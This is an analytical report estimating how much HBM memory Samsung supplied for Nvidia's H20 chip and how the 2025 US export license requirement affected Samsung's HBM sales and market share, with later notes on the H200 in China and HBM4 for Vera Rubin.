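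Converting these volumes into dollars requires a price for HBM3 on a known date, and the public figures are too imprecise. Epoch AI's range of $10 to $20 per GB covers HBM in general. Fan and Wang also reported in August 2025 that Samsung may have been offering HBM3 for the H20 below the market rate, so even an accurate market price might be too high.

### The H20's weight in Samsung's HBM business

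Samsung doesn't publish its total HBM output in bits, so it has to be estimated. iM Securities' *경쟁력 및 주가 회복을 확신하기엔 아직도 너무 많은 변수* (2025), a Korean broker's report on the company, estimates that Samsung shipped a total of 93.1 billion gigabits of DRAM in 2024, or 11.6 billion GB. TrendForce expected HBM to make up 5% of the industry's DRAM capacity that year, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix, Samsung set to benefit from explosive HBM sales growth*. If HBM made up the same share of Samsung's DRAM shipments, the company shipped about 580 million GB of it.

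The 43 million GB is about 7% of that total. The first three rows of the table range from 2% to 15%. The comparison is loose because it compares H20 memory from parts of two years with one year's output, and because the 5% is a share of capacity rather than shipments.

A separate estimate gives a similar result. *Restrictions on Export of AI Chips from NVIDIA and AMD to China* (2025), a TrendForce report published a week after the license requirement, estimated that the H20 and AMD's MI308, another AI chip sold in China, together originally made up about 5% of HBM demand. A sample of the report shows that this was a projection for 2025. TrendForce later put Samsung's share of the world's HBM output that year at 20%. If Samsung had supplied half the memory for the two chips, those sales would have been 2.5% of the world market and 12.5% of Samsung's HBM output. The share of Samsung's output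 would have been about 6% if it had supplied a quarter of the memory, and about 19% if it had supplied three quarters.

These percentages should be higher than the chip-based ones because they include the MI308 and assume a full year of unrestricted sales. Both methods give an estimate of roughly a tenth for the H20's share of Samsung's HBM, but the true share could be well above or below that.

A business of that size probably could not have produced the 70% jump in the third quarter of 2024 by itself. If Samsung's HBM volume that year rose in line with its revenue and the first two quarters were equal, the 580 million GB would include about 84 million GB in the second quarter and 143 million in the third, an increase of roughly 60 million. Two months of H20 production at the rate Nvidia reached that winter needed about 29 million GB from all suppliers. Samsung would have supplied 15 million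 GB of that at a 50% share, or 22 million at 75%, so other customers probably accounted for most of the increase.

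## What the 2025 license requirement did to the business

The license requirement ended almost all H20 sales to China, but the damage to Samsung was probably limited. Samsung's HBM sales had slumped before the requirement, and they grew in the quarter after it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, part of which may have covered memory it had ordered for the H20.

### The notice of 9 April 2025

According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a regulatory filing of 15 April, the US government told the company on 9 April that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The requirement also applied to other countries under US arms embargoes and to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places. On 14 April the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government's stated concern was that the chips might end up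 in a Chinese supercomputer.

The requirement extends to "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". A finished chip could now need a license because of its memory bandwidth. The H20 had been possible because the earlier chip rules did not limit memory bandwidth.

Nvidia's filing contains no numerical limits, but its wording did not rule out a chip with slower memory and links. That probably explains a May 2025 report that Nvidia was considering a cut-down H20 with GDDR, the memory used in graphics cards, instead of HBM. Samsung also makes GDDR, so it might have kept some business, but it would have lost the HBM orders.

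AMD received a similar notice. The Commerce Department said it was imposing the requirement on the H20, AMD's MI308 "and their equivalents", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*. Samsung's HBM3 had passed AMD's tests for the MI300 series, which includes the MI308, so Samsung may have lost orders from both Nvidia and AMD.

### The cost of memory already ordered

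Nvidia initially forecast a charge of up to $5.5 billion for "inventory, purchase commitments, and related reserves". Purchase commitments are orders Nvidia had placed with suppliers and could not freely cancel. When a company can no longer use parts it has committed to buy, it records the expected loss before they arrive. The charge could therefore include HBM that Samsung or SK hynix had not yet delivered, in which case Nvidia bore at least some of the loss on it.

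Nvidia eventually booked a charge of $4.5 billion. According to VectorShift's summary of its May earnings call, the company said the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock, and that the charge was smaller than forecast because it could reuse some materials. Fortune (2025) put the saving at about $1 billion. Nvidia did not identify the materials. HBM3E stacks not yet built into H20s are an obvious candidate, because the H200 also uses HBM3E. Samsung's HBM3 would have been harder to reuse if, as Reuters reported, Nvidia had approved it only for the H20.

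HBM makes up an estimated 35% to 45% of an AI processor's manufacturing cost. If it made up the same share of Nvidia's charge, the memory portion was roughly $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion for all suppliers together. The true figure could be quite different, because Nvidia did not break the charge down into finished chips, parts and undelivered orders.

Investors in Korea reacted mildly. Samsung's shares were down 2.3% on the morning of 16 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Restricts Nvidia 'H20' Exports to China*. An industry official told the newspaper that an immediate effect was unlikely because HBM is made to order. However, making chips to order protects a supplier only for existing orders that the customer honors.

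### Samsung's HBM sales before and after

Samsung's HBM sales fell in the first quarter of 2025, which ended nine days before the notice of the license requirement. Samsung Electronics (2025) blamed export controls on AI chips and customers who were waiting for its improved HBM3E. In January, the company had already forecast the drop, so the April requirement cannot have caused it. The export controls it blamed were presumably those of December 2024, which cut off its direct HBM sales to Chinese companies.

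The H20 was selling very well at the time, and Nvidia expected to sell about $8 billion more of them between May and July. Memory is delivered perhaps three months before the chips are finished, so HBM makers should have been delivering stacks for those sales early in the year. But Samsung's HBM sales fell. Either its H20 business was too small to make up for losses elsewhere, or it was already losing H20 orders to SK hynix. The second explanation fits ZDNet Korea's report that Nvidia switched the chip to HBM3E in early 2025.

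On 30 April, three weeks after the license notice, Samsung told analysts that HBM sales had bottomed out in the first quarter and would probably recover gradually. It warned that tariffs and export controls could make the recovery uneven (Samsung Electronics, *Q1 FY2025 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

Samsung's HBM bit shipments rose 30% in April to June 2025, and HBM3E's share of its HBM volume reached the "high 80%" range, according to the company's *Q2 FY2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

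| | January to March 2025 | April to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's HBM business | Sales fell from the previous quarter | Bit shipments rose 30% |
| Chip division revenue | 25.1 trillion won | 27.9 trillion won |
| Chip division operating profit | 1.1 trillion won | 0.4 trillion won |

HBM3 sales could still have fallen even though total HBM shipments rose. If first-quarter shipments are set at 100, second-quarter shipments were 130. About 17 of those were HBM3 and older types if HBM3E's share was 87%. Samsung did not give HBM3E's first-quarter share on either call. If it was 70%, shipments of HBM3 and older types fell by more than 40%, from 30 to 17. They held steady only if HBM3E's first-quarter share was already about 83%, which seems high given that Samsung had forecast about half for the quarter before.

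HBM3 shipments probably fell sharply after the notice. The license requirement would have contributed, but so would customers' general move to HBM3E, and the figures don't show how much of the fall came from each.

### Two write-downs in one quarter

The chip division's profit fell in the second quarter despite higher revenue, partly because Samsung took inventory value adjustments, which are charges against profit for unsold stock worth less than its recorded value. It took one in its memory business and another in its foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design.

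Samsung Electronics (2025) attributed the foundry charge to US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, but gave no such cause for the memory charge. Asked about the memory charge on the July call, Jaejune Kim, an executive in the memory business, described it as part of "conservative financial management" and expected such costs to fall significantly in the next quarter.

Industry sources linked the memory charge to unsold HBM, and Samsung's other remarks make that plausible. The company had little reason to write down conventional DRAM, because its DRAM stocks had fallen below normal levels and conventional DRAM prices had risen slightly. The charge could also reflect flash storage, because most flash prices were still falling.

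Even if the stock was HBM, it may not have been meant for the H20. Samsung's 12-high HBM3E had reportedly failed Nvidia's tests again in June, and any stacks it had made in expectation of approval would have lost value even without export restrictions. Samsung also had a reason to blame US policy where it could, because the alternative explanation was that its most important potential customer would not accept its product. It did so for the foundry charge but not for memory, which suggests that the H20 was at most a small part of the problem.

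### The fall in market share

Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimated that Samsung's share of the HBM market fell from 41% to 17% in the year to mid-2025, and named restrictions on sales to China as a key reason. The H20 license requirement can explain little of this fall. According to Reuters, Nvidia had not yet approved Samsung's HBM3 for the H20 when Samsung's share was 41%. Samsung won the H20 business later and then lost it, so the 41% included no H20 sales, though keeping them would have made the fall smaller.

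TrendForce estimated that the H20 and MI308 originally made up about 5% of HBM demand. If Samsung had supplied half the memory for both chips and those sales had continued, its HBM share in mid-2025 would have been about 19% instead of 17%. If it had supplied three quarters, its share would have been about 20%.

The December 2024 controls probably mattered more. If direct sales to China made up about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in early 2024, as one of Reuters' sources said, removing them from both Samsung's sales and the total market lowers Samsung's share from 41% to about 33%. With the H20 and MI308 included, restrictions on China might account for roughly 10 of the 24 percentage points. That estimate may be too high, because Chinese companies were stockpiling in early 2024 and would not have kept buying at the same rate.

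Most of the remaining fall probably came from rivals' growth in a market that Samsung could not fully enter. Nvidia reported that its data center revenue rose 73% in the year to April 2025, and its leading chips used HBM3E from SK hynix and Micron. Samsung's 12-high HBM3E reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests until September. SK hynix also lost H20 orders, so the license requirement does not explain why Samsung did so much worse than its main competitor.

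Samsung's own growth figures support this explanation. Its HBM revenue more than tripled between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, and its shipments rose 30% in the second quarter of 2025. Sales in that quarter would have been lower than a year earlier only if they had fallen by about 75% in the first quarter of 2025. Samsung did not disclose the size of the first-quarter fall, and this estimate combines revenue with shipments measured in bits. But unless the fall was that large, Samsung was selling more HBM than a year earlier and losing share because its rivals grew faster.

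Counterpoint's claim is reasonable if "restrictions" includes the controls on HBM itself, but badly overstated if it means only the H20 license requirement.

### The H20's failed return

In July 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. Samsung does not seem to have expected much new HBM3 business from the decision. On 31 July, about two weeks later, it forecast that HBM3E would make up more than 90% of its HBM revenue in the third quarter, which left little room for HBM3. Sedaily's report of a 20% to 30% discount suggests that Samsung may have hoped to sell HBM3E for the H20 instead.

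In August, the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said at the end of the month that the government had not published a regulation to put the payment into effect, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast but estimated it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

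By then the main obstacle was Chinese regulators, who discouraged companies from using the H20, citing security concerns. Some Chinese customers had US approval, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under the new licenses, Quartz reported. Also in August, Nvidia reportedly told Samsung and Amkor, a US company that packages chips, to stop work on the H20.

The reported order is some of the best evidence that Samsung still had a role in the H20 in the summer of 2025. Samsung was most likely supplying HBM, but this is not certain, because the Asia Business Daily reported in April that it also worked with Nvidia on packaging and later stages of production.

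Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July. It sold about $650 million of the chips to a customer outside China, although it had said in May that the H20 had no market there. In the quarter to October, H20 sales were about $50 million, and Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that large orders had never come because of geopolitics and growing competition, according to TrendForce.

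At Epoch AI's average price for 2025, $50 million would buy about 4,400 chips, or roughly 1% of the number Nvidia sold between late January and 9 April. These later sales probably created almost no new demand for memory. Nvidia reversed $180 million of its earlier charge when it made the $650 million sale, so at least some of those chips came from stock it had already written down. It had ample stock left for the smaller sales that followed.

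### The H200 in China

The H200 replaced the H20 in China, but only briefly and on a limited scale. President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications individually, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The arrangement put a 25% tariff on chips shipped to China through the United States. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

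Beijing again held back the business. The Daily Upside reported that Nvidia assumed no data center sales to China in its revenue forecast for the quarter to July 2026. In mid-July a US Commerce Department official said that H200 deliveries had begun but were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Hopper generation includes both the H200 and the H20. On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

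The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. The H20 had brought in about 10% of revenue in the quarter when Nvidia received the April 2025 notice, even though the company could sell the chip for less than three weeks of that quarter's final month.

The stored H200s would contain about 85 million GB of HBM3E, roughly twice the central estimate for all the HBM3 that Samsung supplied for the H20. Memory makers had already delivered it, whether or not the chips ever reach mainland China. Samsung's share of it is unknown. The only report that Samsung supplied HBM3E for the H200 is disputed, and Nvidia later approved Samsung's 12-high stacks, while the H200 appears to use 8-high ones.

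### Samsung's Nvidia business in late 2026

Samsung's business with Nvidia no longer depends on China. When it reported its first-quarter 2026 results, Samsung said it had begun volume sales of HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia platform that follows Blackwell (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Samsung was a second supplier of an aging memory type for the H20, but it now supplies the newest type for Nvidia's leading product. SK hynix remains a major competitor.

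The volumes are also much larger. Each Vera Rubin rack contains 72 processors with eight HBM4 stacks each, or 576 stacks in total. Nvidia said in December that it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which requires at least 576,000 stacks a month from all suppliers. At this rate, Nvidia needs as many stacks in five months as Samsung supplied for the H20 in total (2.7 million, on the central estimate).

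Samsung also relies less on Nvidia than SK hynix does. The brokerage KB Securities expects Nvidia to take 35% of Samsung's HBM shipments in 2027, with Google, Amazon, AMD and other customers taking the rest, according to *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (Nam, 2026). Samsung and SK hynix both aim to start volume shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026). Nvidia is reconsidering which memory to use in Rubin Ultra, a later version of its Rubin platform.
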